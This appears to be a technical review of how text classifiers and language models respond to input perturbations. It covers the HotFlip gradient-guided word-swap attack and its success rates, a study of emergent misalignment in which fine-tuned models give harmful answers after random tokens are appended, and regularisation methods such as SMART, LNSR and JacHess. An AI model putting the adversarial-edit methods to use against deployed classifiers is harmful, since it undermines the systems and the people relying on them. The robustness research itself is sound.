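Finding the most damaging word swap by trial takes many runs of the model. The film review has five replaceable tokens and BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so there are about 150,000 single swaps to try. HotFlip estimates them all from one forward and one backward pass. If $\ell$ is the loss and the token at position $i$ changes from $a$ to $b$, the estimate is

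$$\ell(x_{i: a \to b}) - \ell(x) \approx (e_b - e_a)^\top \nabla_{e_i}\ell(x).$$

Here $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the old and new embeddings, and the gradient describes how the loss changes when the embedding at position $i$ moves slightly. Ebrahimi and colleagues write the same estimate with one-hot vectors, which have a 1 at the token's index in the vocabulary and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table gives the embedding, so the two forms are equal by the chain rule.

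HotFlip treats an insertion as a series of replacements, because it shifts the rest of the word by one place. It handles deletions the same way. To combine several edits, a beam search keeps the most promising edited texts, recomputes the gradient for each, and adds the next edit. It recomputes the gradient because the first edit changes the slopes that determine the effect of the second.

When allowed to change up to 10% of a story's characters, this search fooled the news classifier on more than 90% of the stories tested, even when the wrong class had to reach 90% probability. When the wrong class had to reach only 50%, the search changed 4.18% of the characters on average. People labelled the edited stories almost as accurately as the originals, with median accuracies of 85.7% and 87.5% respectively.

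Word swaps had much less effect under strict rules. In tests on a sentiment classifier, Ebrahimi and colleagues required the two words to have similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they excluded common function words. They found only 41 successful examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the correctly classified test sentences. The number may be small because the classifier is fairly smooth between near-synonyms, but the rules also left few swaps to try.

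### How well the estimate matches the actual change

HotFlip's estimate extends the slope at the original text all the way to the new embedding. As in the earlier curvature example, that distance may be too long for the slope to give a useful prediction. Attackers therefore often use the estimate to shortlist candidates, then run the model on each one.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, varied the length of this shortlist. They attacked GPT-2 at 30% of the token positions, chosen at random, and kept a replacement only if it raised the loss, which is the average negative log-probability per token. The loss rose from 3.92 on clean text to 8.91 when the attack considered only the top-ranked candidate at each position, and to 11.65 with a shortlist of 100.

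Uniformly random tokens at the attacked positions gave a loss of 8.52 in the main experiment, so the top-ranked candidate did only slightly better than chance. The comparison is rough, because a one-candidate attack makes no edit where its candidate fails to raise the loss. The gain from a longer shortlist is also hard to attribute to the gradient, since the best of 100 random tokens would beat a single random token too.

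Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, compared gradient estimates with actual changes in output, though for hidden states rather than embeddings. They gave Qwen3-32B, a text generator with 64 layers, multiple-choice questions in original and reworded form. In 601 pairs, they replaced the last token's state after layer 54 with the state from the reworded prompt. This changed the gap between two answer logits by 0.90 on average, and the gradient estimate of that change was off by 0.18, or about a fifth.

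Some of that error may be numerical, because averaging the gradient along the line between the two states, which is exact in theory, still left an error of 0.13 in the 16-bit computation. Changing the whole prompt, instead of one hidden state, moved the gap by 1.15 on average, so even a perfect estimate for the replaced state would miss part of the effect of rewording.

The estimate did much worse halfway through the network. Hu and colleagues used it on another set of questions to predict which rewordings would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. It ranked a harmful rewording above a harmless one 68% of the time, compared with 87% for the margin on the original question alone. The estimate almost never predicted that a rewording would use up the whole margin, although 193 of 2,394 rewordings changed the answer.

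A swap at the embeddings passes through even more layers, so its estimate may be even less accurate. However, the two tests also differ in their questions and predicted outcomes, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of depth.

### Changing more of the text

Chan and colleagues also applied six types of random edit to 300 passages from Wikipedia articles, at rates of 5%, 30% and 50%. Output divergence is the edit distance between the texts generated from the original and edited passages, divided by the length of the longer generated text. The table gives the averages for GPT-2, with the loss shown as its rise above 3.92.

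| Edit type | Divergence at 5% | At 30% | At 50% | Rise in loss at 5% | At 30% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 2.18 | 3.30 | 2.82 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.99 | 3.28 | 3.05 |
| Random tokens | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 4.65 | 6.32 |
| Random words | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 3.46 | 4.64 |
| Synonyms | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 1.51 | 2.15 |
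| Shuffled tokens | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 2.10 | 3.01 |

Divergence grows less than proportionally with the edit rate for all six types of edit. When the edit rate rises sixfold, from 5% to 30%, divergence rises by a factor of about 1.6 for character edits and 2.8 to 3.5 for the others. Unlike a classifier's logits, divergence cannot exceed 1, so it must level off near that limit, and feedback from already generated text can magnify an early difference.

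The edit types differ partly because some rates are per character and others are per word. If each character changes with probability 5%, a five-letter word stays intact with probability $0.95^5 = 0.77$, so about 23% of such words contain an error. At a character rate of 30%, this share is 83%. Random character changes at a 5% rate give a divergence of 0.54, close to the 0.57 from replacing 30% of the words.

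The loss, by contrast, rises nearly in proportion to the amount of editing. A sixfold increase in editing, from 5% to 30%, makes the rise 4.6 to 5.2 times as large for tokens, words, synonyms and shuffling. This may have little to do with smoothness. If the loss covers the edited text itself, each random token is poorly predicted and raises the average directly, so twice as many such tokens raise it by about twice as much.

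For character edits, the loss even falls between 30% and 50% corruption, probably because heavily corrupted text breaks up into very short tokens. A random character is one of perhaps a hundred possibilities, so the model can predict it better than a random token from a vocabulary of 50,000.

These averages over texts may again hide sudden jumps in individual responses. For shuffling at 5%, the standard deviation of the divergence is 0.145, larger than the mean of 0.111.

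Chan and colleagues also compared hidden states using centred kernel alignment, a measure that equals 1 when two sets of vectors have the same geometry up to rotation and scale. Similarity generally fell as the edit rate rose. Similarity was lowest for character edits and typos and stayed fairly high for shuffling. But most of these edits change the number of tokens, so the measure compares positions that no longer hold the same words. Only random tokens and shuffling keep the positions aligned.

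The choice of replacement matters even at a fixed edit rate. At a 30% edit rate, the HotFlip attack with a shortlist of 50 raised GPT-2's loss to 11.03, compared with 8.52 for random tokens at the same positions. Its average effect was also larger than that of random replacement in the three bigger GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models, at both 5% and 30%. A curve measured on random edits therefore cannot bound the effect of the worst edits, as a certificate must.

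All six models are pretrained generators. Some studies of training penalties for fine-tuned classifiers report how accuracy falls as more tokens are corrupted, but accuracy does not measure how the logit gap changes before a prediction flips.

### Appended tokens in fine-tuned generators

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested language models that fine-tuning had made unusually erratic. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Li and colleagues took eight questions, appended one or a few random tokens in 200 different ways, and sampled 30 answers to each version. Another language model scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

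The average score varied widely between versions of the same question, with a mean spread of 52 to 74 points in four fine-tuned models. Li and colleagues tried to predict this variation from the distance between each version's activations in the original model and the centre of the fine-tuning data. This distance had predicted harmfulness well across prompts with different meanings, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. For appended tokens, the correlation was only −0.06 to −0.12 in the three models tested.

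The perturbation size in a Lipschitz bound would be the distance from the original prompt to the edited one, which is not the distance measured here. A point can move far around a circle without changing its distance from the centre. The weak correlation therefore does not show that large and small internal changes have equally large effects.

Direction predicted the scores better. Li and colleagues fitted a direction in activation space to the scores of 822 other prompts. Positions along it correlated with the effects of appended tokens at 0.53 to 0.75, and with the effects of paraphrases at 0.33 to 0.42. They calculated these correlations after grouping the versions into bins and averaging, which usually gives stronger correlations than single prompts would.

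Hu and colleagues measured how far rewording a question moved the model's hidden state, and this distance had some value in predicting whether the answer would change. When one rewording of a question changed the answer and another did not, the one that changed the answer had moved the hidden state farther in 68% of the pairs.

### Separating an effect from sampling noise

Some of the spread that Li and colleagues found must be sampling noise, because a generator can answer the same prompt differently. If single scores have a standard deviation of 35, an average over 30 answers has a standard error of 6.4. The highest and lowest of 200 such averages would typically differ by about 35 points even if the appended tokens had no effect. The correlations with a direction fitted on other prompts suggest that the tokens do cause part of the spread.

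*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes a permutation test for whether editing a prompt changes a language model's answers. The test samples $k$ answers to the original prompt and $k$ to the edited one, and converts each answer to a vector that represents its meaning. It then measures the similarity between pairs of answers to the original prompt, and between answers to the original prompt and answers to the edited one. The effect size $T$ is the distance between these two distributions of similarities.

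To find out how large $T$ would be by chance, the test pools all $2k$ answers, splits them at random into two groups of $k$, and recalculates $T$. It repeats this $B$ times. If $c$ of the random splits give a value at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + c}{1 + B}.$$

The test shuffles the answers, not the similarities, because similarities that share an answer are correlated. Shuffling requires no new runs of the model.

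Effect sizes are hard to interpret without p-values. Rauba and colleagues preceded a medical question with an instruction to act as a particular character. For GPT-4, four medical roles gave effect sizes of 0.20 to 0.25, none of them statistically significant, while "comedian" gave 0.32 with a p-value below 0.001. An effect size of 0.2 can therefore be due to noise alone, but a high p-value may only mean that the sample was too small to detect a real effect.

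Testing many edits also produces false alarms. Rauba and colleagues tested eight roles on nine models, and 18 of the 72 results had a p-value below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about four. They recommend dividing the threshold by the number of tests. For 200 appended-token versions, the threshold becomes 0.00025, and a p-value that low requires at least 3,999 random splits.

A classifier normally returns the same logits for the same text, so measuring the effect of a single edit doesn't require a test for sampling noise. Sampling noise is present when an experiment averages over randomly chosen edits or texts.

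### Text representations with proven bounds

Catellier, Vaiter and Garreau (2023), in *On the Robustness of Text Vectorizers*, prove limits on how much replacing words can change some simple text representations. They measure the change to the text by the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ. For concatenated embeddings, the limit grows with the square root of this distance, as in the earlier word-substitution example, where $k$ swaps move the input by at most $1.5\sqrt{k}$.

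TF-IDF, an older representation, ignores word order. Its vector has one entry per vocabulary word, equal to the word's share of the text times a weight $v$. Words that occur in fewer documents have larger weights. In a text of $T$ words, replacing one occurrence of word $a$ with word $b$ lowers the entry for $a$ by $v_a/T$ and raises the entry for $b$ by $v_b/T$. The vector therefore moves by at most $\sqrt{2}\,v_{\max}/T$, where $v_{\max}$ is the largest weight, and $k$ replacements move it by at most $k$ times this bound.

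Catellier and colleagues prove a similar bound, $4m_{\max}v_{\max}k/T$, where $m_{\max}$ is the number of times the most frequent word appears. Both bounds are proportional to the share of words replaced, with different constants. With $T = 200$, $v_{\max} = 8$ and $m_{\max} = 10$, their bound for one replacement is 1.6, while the direct calculation gives 0.057.

The bound extends to a linear classifier on top of TF-IDF. If the classifier's logit gap has a gradient of length 10, one replacement in the 200-word text changes the gap by at most 0.57, so seven replacements cannot change a prediction with a margin of 4.

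Even here, the actual response may not be proportional to the number of replacements. Replacing the same word $k$ times with the same substitute moves the vector $k$ times as far as one replacement, but replacing $k$ different words with $k$ different substitutes of equal weight changes separate entries, so the distance grows only with $\sqrt{k}$.

Software usually rescales the TF-IDF vector to length 1. For the rescaled vector, Catellier and colleagues prove a bound proportional to $\sqrt{k/T}$ when few words change. As printed, their condition on $k$ excludes even a single replacement, so it presumably refers to the share $k/T$. In their experiments on film reviews, the largest distance they found fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$ for five replacements and grew no faster than $\sqrt{k}$ for a fixed text, as predicted.

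They also prove a Lipschitz bound for paragraph vectors (doc2vec), which is harder because the representation has no explicit formula. For each new text, the method searches for the vector that best helps to predict every word from its neighbours. Replacing one word affects only the predictions in which it is the target or a neighbour, and these are a small share of the total in a long text.

### Why no single text metric fits every task

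A classifier should sometimes respond strongly to a word replacement. *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "I am happy" and "I am sad", which differ by one word, or four character edits. A classifier of sentence structure should treat them alike, but a sentiment classifier should give opposite answers, so a metric that ignores the task cannot be right for both.

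Under the margin rule, this objection limits what can be certified. Suppose a sentiment classifier gets both sentences right with margins $m_1$ and $m_2$. One replacement then changes the gap between its two logits by $m_1 + m_2$, so its Lipschitz constant $L$ per word is at least that large. The smaller margin is therefore at most $L/2$, which gives a safe radius of at most half a word. No global constant per word can certify both sentences against one replacement, however well the classifier works. A metric that allows only synonym swaps avoids this conflict, but someone has to decide which words are synonyms for the task.

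Sun and colleagues instead replace the text metric with distance inside the model, and the change in output with the change in loss. For a text $x$ with correct label $y$, they define its volatility at layer $k$ as

$$\sigma_k(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_{(x', y')} \left[ \frac{|\ell(f(x), y) - \ell(f(x'), y')|}{d_k(h_k(x), h_k(x'))} \right],$$

where $h_k$ is the hidden representation, $d_k$ a distance between representations, and the average runs over other labelled texts. A model is $\epsilon$-knowledge continuous if its average volatility is below $\epsilon$.

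Volatility gives sensible results for this example. If the model classifies both sentences correctly, each with a loss of 0.02, they contribute nothing to each other's volatility, even though the predicted class changes. If it calls "I am sad" positive with a loss of 4, and the two representations are 0.5 apart, the ratio of the loss difference to the distance is about 8. Volatility is an average over realistic inputs, so unlike a Lipschitz constant, which is a maximum over all inputs, it ignores regions of embedding space that correspond to no text.

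The average is also a weakness. Sun and colleagues state a probabilistic guarantee for texts whose representations lie within $\delta$ of a reference set $A$. The share of these texts whose loss differs from that of other texts by more than $\eta$ on average is at most $\epsilon\delta/(\eta(1 - P(A)))$. As printed, the guarantee seems to fail for isolated groups.

Suppose 1% of texts form a tight cluster with a loss of 10, and all other texts have a loss of 0 and lie at a distance of 100 from it. The average volatility is then just under 0.002. With the cluster as $A$, $\delta = 1$ and $\eta = 5$, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.04% on the share of texts within distance $\delta$ of $A$ that exceed the limit $\eta$. The actual share is 100%, because all of those texts belong to the cluster. The guarantee appears to need a further condition that rules out such cases.

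Across several language models trained on IMDB film reviews, average volatility explained 35% of the variation in the success rate of TextFooler, an automated word-substitution attack. Differences in scale between the models may have made this comparison less precise, because volatility depends on the scale of the hidden representations, just as a Jacobian norm depends on the scale of the embeddings.

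Sun and colleagues also added a volatility term to the training loss. BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 47.9% to 75.1%, and its accuracy on unedited reviews rose from 93.6% to 94.8%. On ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult inference questions, most gains were much smaller, and one of the three models lost 1.7 points on the hardest part. Even when an attack fails, a successful edit may still exist.

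A user who has a bound in hidden space must still relate it to text. To learn whether a typo is safe, the user must know how far the typo moves the hidden representation, which depends on the tokenizer and every layer before that representation.

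## Training with penalties on sensitivity

Sun and colleagues made BERT more resistant to word substitutions by adding a volatility term to the training loss. Many methods for smoothing a fine-tuned classifier follow the same pattern and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary loss on labelled texts, and $\mathcal{R}$ is a smoothness penalty that grows with the classifier's sensitivity to its input. The factor $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. Each training step estimates both terms on a small batch of texts and changes the weights to lower the sum.

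A smoothness penalty does not guarantee a bound on the classifier's sensitivity. The sum that training minimizes can be low even if the penalty is high for a few texts, and training evaluates the penalty only at or very near the training texts.

### The worst change within a small ball

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, brought a worst-case penalty to the fine-tuning of language models. Earlier work had used similar penalties in semi-supervised learning and image classification. If $f(x)$ is the vector of class probabilities for an embedded text $x$, the penalty is

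$$\mathcal{R} = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|\tilde x_i - x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell_s\big(f(\tilde x_i), f(x_i)\big),$$

where $\ell_s$ is the KL divergence between the two distributions, added up in both directions. Every embedding entry may move by up to $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$.

Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so each training step approximates it. The step first adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $10^{-5}$ to the embeddings, because the gradient of $\ell_s$ is zero at $x$. It then computes the gradient at the noisy embeddings, rescales it so that its largest entry is 1, moves the embeddings by 0.001 times this gradient, and clips every entry to within $10^{-5}$ of its original value. Finally, it multiplies the penalty at the resulting point by a $\lambda$ of 1, 3 or 5 and adds it to the loss.

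SMART also keeps the classifier's predictions close to those made with a running average of its earlier weights. This limits how fast the classifier changes during training, rather than how sensitive it is to its input.

For two classes, $\ell_s$ equals the change in probability times the change in the logit gap $g$. The largest change in the gap within such a small ball is about $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute entries of the gradient, so

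$$\ell_s \approx p(1-p)\,\epsilon^2\,\|\nabla g\|_1^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the predicted class. This supports the description by Jiang and colleagues of their penalty as a measure of local Lipschitz continuity. But the factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at the decision boundary and only 0.018 for a logit gap of 4, so the same slope counts 14 times less there. Training can therefore lower the penalty by making predictions more confident, without making the logits any smoother.

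The ball is also very small. A perturbation of the seven-token review has a Euclidean length of at most 0.0007, less than 1/500 the length of the synonym swap in the earlier example, which was 0.4. If the gradient of the gap has length 2, spread evenly over the 5,376 entries, the gap changes by at most 0.0015 and the penalty is about $4 \times 10^{-8}$, while the ordinary loss for this text is 0.018. Even with $\lambda = 5$, the gradient would have to be about 100 times as long for the penalty to reach a tenth of the loss. Real classifiers may be that steep, but the accuracy results alone are not enough to confirm it.

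SMART raised BERT-base's accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. RTE has about 2,500 training examples. On SST-2, which has 67,000, accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.0%. Combined with multi-task training, SMART scored 89.9 on the GLUE leaderboard in December 2019, slightly ahead of T5, which scored 89.7 with about thirty times as many parameters.

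It is less clear how much of this gain came from smoothness. On RTE, accuracy was 70.8% without the smoothness penalty and 71.2% without the part that slows down changes in the predictions, so either part alone produced nearly the whole gain. The smoothness penalty mattered more on MNLI, a larger inference task, where leaving it out removed 0.8 of the 1.1 points gained.

Jiang and colleagues tested robustness on ANLI, a set of difficult inference questions. RoBERTa-large trained only on ANLI scored 56.9% on the test set with SMART, compared with 51.9% without it in an earlier study. This score does not measure sensitivity to a perturbation, because the questions are fixed and are not edited versions of texts that the classifier gets right. The paper's main text does not report a local Lipschitz constant after training.

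### Random noise at every layer

Searching for a bad direction takes extra passes through the network. In R3F (2020), Aghajanyan and colleagues dropped the search and compared the outputs for clean and randomly perturbed inputs. Hua, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Noise Stability Regularization for Improving BERT Fine-tuning*, extended the comparison to the layers in between. Their penalty, LNSR, is

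$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_{r=b}^{L} w_r\, \|h_r(z + \varepsilon) - h_r(z)\|_2^2,$$

where $z$ is the input of layer $b$, $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise, and $h_r(z)$ is the output that layer $r$ produces when layer $b$ receives $z$. In their experiments, all the layer weights $w_r$ were 1.

Each training step draws the noise, runs the network on the clean and the noisy input, sums the squared distances between the two runs' outputs at every layer from $b$ onward, and updates the weights using the ordinary loss plus this sum. *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents the later version of the method, in which the noise is about 5% as long as the vector it perturbs.

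The idea of penalizing sensitivity came from measurements on BERT-large. Injected noise shrank quickly in the lower layers but behaved erratically in the upper ones, and fine-tuned models with higher accuracy usually had less sensitive upper layers. This correlation doesn't establish whether lowering the sensitivity makes a model more accurate.

For a single output $g$ and noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each entry, a second-order expansion of the expected penalty gives

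$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g(x+\varepsilon) - g(x))^2\big] \approx \sigma^2\|\nabla g\|_2^2 + \frac{\sigma^4}{4}\Big(\mathrm{Tr}(H)^2 + 2\|H\|_F^2\Big).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes curvature. The 2022 paper derives a slightly different Hessian term. Its summary formula weights both slope and curvature by $\sigma^2$, but its derivation gives curvature a weight of $\sigma^4$. The difference is large when the noise is small. For a function of one variable with slope 2 and second derivative 10, the expression is $4\sigma^2 + 75\sigma^4$. The curvature term makes up 0.2% of this total at $\sigma = 0.01$ and 16% at $\sigma = 0.1$.

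The average penalty over many draws of tiny random noise depends on the full length of the gradient, even though the output changes little in most random directions. For a model with a single output, this length is the spectral norm of the Jacobian, so training with random noise can penalise the slope in the steepest direction.

When a model has many outputs, training with noise penalises the squared Frobenius norm. A layer that stretches all 768 directions by a factor of 2 has a spectral norm of 2 and a Frobenius norm of 55. If it stretched one direction by a factor of 10 and reduced the others to zero, the penalty would be about 30 times lower, but the layer would be five times as sensitive in its worst direction. Larger noise does not solve this problem, because random draws rarely land in a steep region that covers only a few directions.

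The 2021 paper describes LNSR as minimising the Lipschitz constant in a region around the input. The 2022 paper makes the more cautious claim that random noise is likely, but not guaranteed, to lower the constant. Hua and colleagues defend using random noise by arguing that worst-case directions are rare in real data and that training on them can harm accuracy on clean inputs. This argument is reasonable if the goal is accuracy on ordinary text, but it does not help with a certificate, which has to cover the worst direction.

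The later paper also introduced noise that stays close to real words. For each token embedding, the method takes the differences to the ten nearest embeddings, makes them orthogonal to each other, and sums them with random weights. The table gives average scores over 25 training runs of BERT-large. In MRPC, the model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases, and in STS-B, it rates how similar their meanings are.

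| Task | No penalty | SMART | LNSR | LNSR, near-word noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 70.1 | 72.2 | 73.3 | 74.3 |
| MRPC | 87.6 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 87.9 |
| CoLA | 60.5 | 63.2 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| STS-B | 89.4 | 90.1 | 90.2 | 90.3 |

All three methods improve on ordinary fine-tuning, but their ranking is less certain. On CoLA, LNSR scores 0.2 points higher than SMART, while the standard deviation across single runs is more than 1 point. With RoBERTa-large on RTE, SMART scored 82.4 and the original LNSR scored 81.5.

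Some of the gain came from the noise alone. When Hua and colleagues trained BERT-large on embeddings with near-word noise and no penalty, its RTE score rose by 3.0 points to 73.1, compared with a gain of 4.2 points with the penalty. Ordinary Gaussian noise without a penalty gave only 70.6.

LNSR seems to work partly by reducing overfitting. On RTE, it lowered average accuracy on the training examples from 95.9% to 90.7% while raising it on new ones. All four tasks have fewer than 10,000 training examples. On SQuAD, a much larger question-answering set, the share of exactly correct answers from BERT-large rose only from 86.75% to 86.88%, or to 86.95% with near-word noise. The main results in both papers are task scores and don't include local Lipschitz constants for the penalised models.

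### Jacobian and Hessian norms

A penalty can also act on the derivatives directly. Jacobian regularisation, which Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida proposed in 2019, penalises the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the input. Cross-Hölder regularisation, which Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft proposed in 2020, adds the norm of the logits' Hessian. Jukić and Šnajder, in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models* (journal version 2025), applied both to text classifiers and developed JacHess, which penalises the two norms at every layer:

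$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\lambda_1^{(k)}\|J^{(k)}\|_F + \lambda_2^{(k)}\sum_{d \in D^{(k)}}\|H_d^{(k)}\|_F\Big).$$

$J^{(k)}$ is the Jacobian from the embeddings to the output of layer $k$, and $H_d^{(k)}$ is the Hessian of entry $d$ of that output. Hessians for all the hundreds or thousands of entries would take too much computation, so $D^{(k)}$ is a small random sample of them.

A training step estimates the Jacobian norm with the random projections described earlier. For the Hessian, it computes the gradient of one output entry with respect to the embeddings, takes the dot product of that gradient with a random vector, and differentiates the result with respect to the embeddings again. It then differentiates the whole penalty with respect to the weights and updates them.

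Computing the penalty doesn't require labels, so the more successful version of JacHess alternates between minimising the ordinary loss on labelled texts and minimising the penalty alone on 1,000 unlabelled ones. With Llama 2, a text generator with 7 billion parameters, training took an estimated 3.2 times as long when the two sets were the same size, and about 1.22 times as long when the unlabelled set was a tenth the size of the labelled one.

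The preprint Jukić and Šnajder (2024) sets the layer weights to $\xi\,\mathrm{softmax}(-j)$, where the vector $j$ contains the layers' Jacobian norms before fine-tuning and $\xi$ is a constant. Surprisingly, this gives the most sensitive layer the weakest penalty. For three layers with norms of 1, 2 and 3, for example, the weights are in the ratio 0.67 : 0.24 : 0.09. The aim is to preserve how smoothness varies across the pretrained model's layers, not to minimise the model's largest slope.

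### Slope, curvature and proportional response

Lowering the slope makes the output change less, but it does not make the response more proportional. In the earlier example, with a slope of 2 and a curvature limit of 10, the linear prediction was guaranteed to be within 10% up to a distance of 0.04. The table shows how this distance changes if training lowers the slope, the curvature or both.

| Slope | Curvature limit | Distance with at most 10% error |
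|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.04 |

Jacobian regularisation, SMART and LNSR with small noise act almost entirely on the slope, so they could shorten the range over which proportionality is guaranteed. Cross-Hölder regularisation and JacHess act on both the slope and the curvature, and they lengthen the range only if they reduce the curvature by a larger factor than the slope.

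Even a Hessian penalty measures curvature only at the input text, but the guarantee requires a limit that holds along the whole step. For example, the smooth step function from the experiments on growing perturbations, $f(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-20(t-0.5)})$, has a slope of 0.0009 and a second derivative of 0.018 at $t = 0$. A penalty at that point is therefore close to zero, even though the slope reaches 5 at $t = 0.5$.

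### JacHess on text classifiers

Jukić and Šnajder fine-tuned BERT, Llama 2 and three sizes of the text generator OPT on eight GLUE tasks. They capped the larger training sets at 10,000 examples and trained each model five times per task. For the two largest models, they used LoRA instead of updating all the weights. To test robustness to changes in the text, they then replaced up to 20% of the tokens with the tokenizer's placeholder for unknown words.

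Each cell below gives the average score on clean text, followed by the score with 20% of tokens corrupted. All three penalties use the unlabelled texts.

| Model | No penalty | Jacobian | Cross-Hölder | JacHess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.2 → 67.1 | 75.3 → 68.0 | 76.2 → 68.4 | 78.3 → 72.9 |
| OPT-125M | 69.4 → 61.3 | 70.4 → 64.2 | 71.5 → 64.8 | 73.9 → 70.4 |
| OPT-6.7B | 84.4 → 78.7 | 85.0 → 79.9 | 85.0 → 79.6 | 87.0 → 81.3 |
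| Llama-2-7B | 86.8 → 78.6 | 86.3 → 80.4 | 86.6 → 79.6 | 89.5 → 82.9 |

JacHess has the highest score in every row, before and after corruption. For OPT-1.3B, which was not part of the corruption test, it raised the average on clean text from 82.6 to 84.6.

JacHess had a less uniform effect on how many points each model lost to corruption. It reduced the loss from 8.1 to 5.4 points in BERT and from 8.1 to 3.5 in OPT-125M. OPT-6.7B lost 5.7 points with or without JacHess, so the advantage from JacHess was the same on corrupted text as on clean text. Llama 2 lost 8.2 points without a penalty, 6.6 with JacHess, and 5.9 with the plain Jacobian penalty on the logits. Penalising the logits alone therefore did help against corrupted tokens, though the score on clean text was lower.

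To test continuous perturbations, Jukić and Šnajder added Gaussian noise of increasing size to the embeddings of Llama 2. JacHess remained more accurate than both ordinary fine-tuning and Cross-Hölder regularisation as the noise grew. Like token corruption, this tests random changes, and an attacker who chooses the change could reduce accuracy further.

Most of the accuracy gain seems to depend on the Hessian term. The next table shows results for different numbers of output entries per layer whose Hessian is included in the penalty. When that number is 0, only the Jacobian term remains.

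| Model | No penalty | 0 entries | 10 entries | 50 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.2 | 76.4 | 78.3 | 75.4 |
| OPT-125M | 69.4 | 69.8 | 73.9 | 71.3 |
| OPT-1.3B | 82.6 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 83.1 |
| OPT-6.7B | 84.4 | 84.9 | 86.8 | 85.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.8 | 87.3 | 89.5 | 88.0 |

In Llama 2, the Jacobian term alone raised the score by 0.5 points, and adding ten Hessian entries raised it by another 2.2. All five models scored lower with 50 entries than with ten, which Jukić and Šnajder attribute to too much smoothing. But the penalty sums the Hessian norms instead of averaging them, so with fixed weights, using 50 entries also makes the Hessian term about five times as large. A smaller $\lambda_2$ might have avoided the drop.

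The choice of layers also mattered. When JacHess acted only on the logits, Llama 2 scored 87.4 and BERT scored 74.3, below its unpenalised 75.2. Penalising the most sensitive layers most strongly was worse still, with Llama 2 scoring 81.9, almost 5 points below ordinary fine-tuning. This weighting should do well if the benefit comes from lowering the largest slopes, so the scores fit better with the view that the penalty helps preserve what the model learned in pretraining.

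Extra unlabelled text is also part of the explanation. Trained only on labelled texts, JacHess reached 87.6 for Llama 2 and 85.2 for OPT-6.7B. Task-adaptive pretraining, which continues language-model training on unlabelled text from the task and has no smoothness penalty, reached 87.5 and 85.8. When JacHess also had unlabelled text, it beat task-adaptive pretraining by 2.0 points for Llama 2 and 1.2 for OPT-6.7B.

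These gains were measured with a cap on training data, which limits how far they generalise. On MNLI with 10,000 examples, BERT scored 70.0 without a penalty and 72.3 with JacHess. Jiang and colleagues obtained 84.5 with ordinary fine-tuning on all 393,000 examples. If the penalty helps by compensating for missing data, it may help less when the full training set is available.

Jukić and Šnajder mark many of their improvements as statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. If their test compared five runs with five others, its smallest possible p-value was 0.008. A result with that p-value would remain significant after a Holm-Bonferroni correction only if the correction covered at most six comparisons, so the significance marks would depend on how they grouped the tests.

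JacHess also helped when a classifier was trained on one data set and tested on another. For Llama 2 trained on QQP, a set of question pairs, and tested on MRPC, the score rose from 79.0 to 86.1. For both Llama 2 and OPT-6.7B, JacHess beat the other two penalties on five of six such pairs of data sets. The exception was transfer from SST-2 to the longer film reviews of IMDB.

### Calibration and the scale of the logits

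A well-calibrated classifier is right about as often as its predicted probabilities imply, so about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% probability are correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted probability and accuracy. On six two-class tasks, JacHess halved this error for Llama 2, from 0.034 to 0.017, and lowered it for BERT from 0.042 to 0.035. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, fell from 0.167 to 0.089 for Llama 2. Part of that fall must come from higher accuracy, because the Brier score also counts wrong predictions.

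Training can shrink a classifier's Jacobian and improve its calibration without making it more robust. If training halves all the logits of an overconfident classifier, a probability of 0.982 falls to 0.881 and the Jacobian norm halves, but every safe radius stays the same.

Such an effect would be easy to detect by comparing the ratio of margin to slope with and without the penalty. Jukić and Šnajder do not report the Jacobian norm after training, although their penalty contains an estimate of it. Their experiments therefore do not show how much JacHess lowered the slopes or whether the safe radii grew.

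### Penalising the attention pattern

Yudin and colleagues bound the slope of an attention head, and their penalty, JaSMin, targets the softmax factor in that bound. The penalty is summed over heads and layers, and it pushes attention towards being either nearly uniform or almost entirely on one token.

Pushing attention to either of these extremes makes the affected heads hard to train because, as Yudin and colleagues show, the gradient through the attention weights vanishes at both.

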